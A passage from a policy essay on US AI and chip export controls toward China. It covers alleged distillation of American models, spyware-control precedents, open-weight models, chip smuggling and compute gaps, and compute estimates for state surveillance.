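AI services raise the same problem of identifying the customer. OpenAI and Google supplied services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report cited by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military. The sales were legal because that list doesn't restrict subsidiaries' access to AI services. Google said it allowed use in Singapore under terms that forbid distillation,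 and OpenAI said it served some Chinese-owned companies in places where it could enforce its protections.

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic wrote to the Senate Banking Committee accusing Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models through nearly 29 million exchanges. The accounts averaged about 1,160 exchanges each, fewer than many ordinary business customers would make, so they might have been hard to spot individually. These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with Alibaba. OpenAI, another competitor, separately suspended developers affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected distillation.

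If the allegation is right, the amount of data was large enough to matter. In January 2025 DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to transfer much of its R1 model's reasoning ability to smaller models. Alibaba would have collected about 36 times as many exchanges, though some may not have been useful for training.

Distillation is still a limited substitute for access. A company that distills a stronger model needs its own compute to train and run the result, and it has to wait until the stronger model is available. Distillation therefore helps a follower stay close behind the leader more than it helps the follower overtake.

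Distillation also matters for domestic repression, because if a Chinese firm has copied some of an American model's abilities into its own model, the American company cannot control which police forces use that model.

### What happened with spyware

The Atlantic Council compares these problems with earlier attempts to control spyware. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries to control exports of arms and sensitive technology, added spyware to their control list. But some countries never joined, and others enforced the rules loosely. The think tank's *Mythical Beasts* project, which mapped the spyware market from 1992 to 2024, found that vendors set up subsidiaries in other countries to get around restrictions. The Israeli company QuaDream used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers when export controls restricted its sales.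 Investors' money also crossed borders, which made it hard to tell who owned which companies.

The think tank concludes that controls on named companies and countries go out of date too quickly. It would instead require ownership checks throughout the chain of resellers and customers, and track individuals who move from a restricted firm to a new one.

The comparison between spyware and AI holds for company ownership, but in spyware mostly the sellers moved, while in AI mainly the buyers set up abroad. A spyware firm can move easily because it needs little more than programmers and laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI can't easily move to escape American law, and they don't want to supply the Chinese military. A government can ask much more of a few willing sellers than it could of spyware vendors who were trying to avoid it.

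Chips are somewhere in between. Nvidia cooperates to some extent, but its chips pass through server makers, distributors and cloud companies, any of which may have a reason not to ask where the chips are going.

### Open-weight models

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. According to Tech Policy Press, when a company offers a model as a service, access to the model's abilities crosses the border, and the company can end that access. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

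Governments can still act at several points:

- **Before publication.** A developer can decide not to release the weights, or its government can forbid it. On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to its export control list, and required companies to register exports of them in the meantime. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) asks whether Beijing wants to hold back open models.
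- **The chips that run the model.** Even a model with a trillion weights can fit in the memory of two ordinary eight-chip H100 servers. Chip controls can't prevent use on that scale, but they can limit how many copies a government runs at once.
- **Companies that host the model.** US politicians have discussed making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are possible, according to Lawfare, a legal and security publication. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have warned against broad restrictions.
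- **Later versions.** Published weights don't improve on their own. A government that relies on them will fall behind if developers stop publishing better ones.

Holding companies liable for hosting an open model would not keep it from the Chinese police, who can run it themselves. Such liability would mostly affect American customers. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so the United States can influence their release only indirectly, mainly through the chips that Chinese companies use to train them.

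### Chinese chips and total compute

The effect of denying China advanced chips depends on what it can make itself. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, assumes that smugglers will take 276,000 chips to China in 2026, 4% of what American chipmakers planned to produce (Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026)). That implies planned American production of 6.9 million chips, about 34 times Kessler's maximum for Huawei in 2025. The gap in computing power would be even larger, because Huawei's best chip in 2025 was at most about as good as an H100.

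Huawei has probably increased its output since then. It says its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, but an early launch doesn't show how many it can make. According to Epoch AI, export controls on chipmaking machines make Chinese chips more expensive to produce in large numbers, and the software that runs on them is unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, and to accept the extra cost of Chinese chips when they can't get Western ones.

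According to Chinese companies' own data, reported by Expansión, only two of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips.

Estimates of the overall American lead differ. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI compute. But according to the analysis of cloud rentals, American cloud companies own about 16 million H100-equivalents, only six times ChinaTalk's figure for China. Part of the difference is that ChinaTalk counts rented chips as Chinese, even when an American company owns them. The estimates may also be from different dates, and the totals are growing fast.

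China is short of computing power, though the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The US company xAI's planned Colossus 2 data centre, with 1.2 million Blackwell chips, would have about as much computing power as ChinaTalk estimates all of China has.

Smugglers will also have to move more computing power each year to keep their share of the market. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. It estimates that smugglers moved about 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. At that growth rate, they would need to move about 1.2 million in 2026 to keep the same share.

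### The gap between the best models

China's large chip shortage has produced only a small gap in capability. Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, close to Amodei's estimate.

A rough calculation suggests that a shortage of compute alone would produce a lag twice as long as the measured gap. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, a country with a sixteenth of the leader's compute and equally good algorithms would be about 13 months behind.

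Chinese companies may be able to build more capable AI than a count of China's chips would suggest, for several reasons. They may put more of their compute into training and less into serving customers. They can read American research, and distillation lets them copy some results without repeating the work. They also rent chips abroad, which a count of China's own chips would miss.

The tests may also overstate these models' abilities. A model trained on another model's answers can do well on familiar kinds of questions but worse on long, unfamiliar tasks. The comparison also covers only released models, and American companies hold back some of their best systems. The gap between the two countries' best systems could therefore be larger than the gap between their released models.

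The United States would probably have had some lead over China without the controls, and nobody has measured how large. The six and a half months is therefore not a measure of how much the controls have delayed China.

### Whether the controls slowed China or spurred it on

FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, argues that well-designed controls delay and degrade China's ability to train and use advanced AI (2025). Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that controls probably limit Chinese companies' compute, but argues that the companies are adapting by making their models more efficient. An essay in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that denying access keeps the United States ahead. Huang says the controls have helped to create China's competing chip industry.

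These claims partly concern different technologies and time periods. Export controls could make Chinese models worse this year and Chinese chips better in 2030, so evidence about DeepSeek's latest model does not settle whether they will help Huawei make better chips.

Restricting chip sales also helps Huawei, which gains a customer if Nvidia can't sell to Alibaba. Restricting sales of chipmaking machines hurts Huawei, because it can make fewer chips for that customer if ASML can't sell its best machines to Chinese factories. Huang's argument is therefore much stronger against restrictions on chips than against restrictions on the machines. Just Security doubts that controls can decide who leads in AI, but accepts that those on chipmaking equipment still impose meaningful costs and delays.

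A simple comparison of China before and after the controls of October 2022 would be misleading, because for a year Nvidia could still legally sell China chips that were nearly as good as the banned ones. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Congress that Nvidia's sales to China in that period exceeded $9 billion. China's drive for self-sufficiency also began before the controls. Its government set up a large national fund for the chip industry in 2014, and by the summer of 2022 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making chips with a fairly advanced process.

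A better test would compare technologies that the United States restricted with similar ones that it didn't. If Chinese toolmakers gained market share faster in the restricted types of machine, and began to do so only when the restrictions started, that would be evidence that the controls sped up self-sufficiency. If Chinese output of advanced chips also grew more slowly than output of older chips, which are made with machines that were easier to buy, that would be evidence that the controls slowed China as well. Researchers would need to allow for Chinese subsidies, because Washington restricts the technologies that matter most and Beijing subsidises them for the same reason.

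Sudden policy changes, such as the ban on Nvidia's H20 from April to July 2025, could help test whether American controls are the main reason Chinese companies buy from Huawei. If they are, orders from Huawei should have risen during the ban and fallen after it. But Beijing restricted H20 imports itself once sales could resume, so the periods during and after the ban are not a clean comparison. Beijing's restrictions are evidence for Amodei's view that China wants its own chips whether or not it can buy American ones. Someone who agrees with Huang could reply that the earlier controls had already taught Beijing not to depend on American suppliers.

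Chinese developers go to a lot of trouble and expense to get American chips, which they would be unlikely to do if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful. So the export controls are putting them at a disadvantage now. It is still unknown whether the controls will also make China independent of Nvidia sooner.

### Training a leading model and watching a population

Advocates usually claim only that controls delay China. A delay might be enough for the dominance claim, but a police force doesn't need to stay ahead of rivals. It needs a model that is good enough and the chips to run it, and it can use both for years.

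If about 8,000 H100s could read everything that a billion people write or say, China already has hundreds of times the computing power it needs to do this. But more thorough surveillance would take much more computing power. The table takes ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents as China's total. For video, it assumes 500 million cameras and 250 tokens per image.

| What the government processes each day | Weights the model uses | H100s needed | Share of China's compute |
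|---|---|---|---|
| One day of everyone's words | 10 billion | 8,000 | 0.3% |
| One day of everyone's words | 100 billion | 80,000 | 3% |
| The past 30 days of everyone's words | 10 billion | 240,000 | 9% |
| The past 30 days of everyone's words | 100 billion | 2.4 million | 86% |
| One image from every camera every 10 seconds | 10 billion | 630,000 | 22% |
| One image from every camera every second | 10 billion | 6.3 million | 225% |

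Chip controls can't prevent the kinds of surveillance in the top two rows, because even Huawei's 2025 chip output would have been enough for them. Controls might make the kinds in the last three rows impractical, at least for now, because the government would have to take chips from companies that are trying to build leading models. But it could avoid using most of that computing power by screening with small models first and passing only suspicious cases to larger ones. Ordinary face recognition also needs far less computing power than a language model.

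Smaller dictatorships are even harder to stop from getting enough chips, since one with ten million subjects would need only about 80 H100s to read their messages. According to Epoch AI, one vendor of smuggled chips told The New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 from him at a time.
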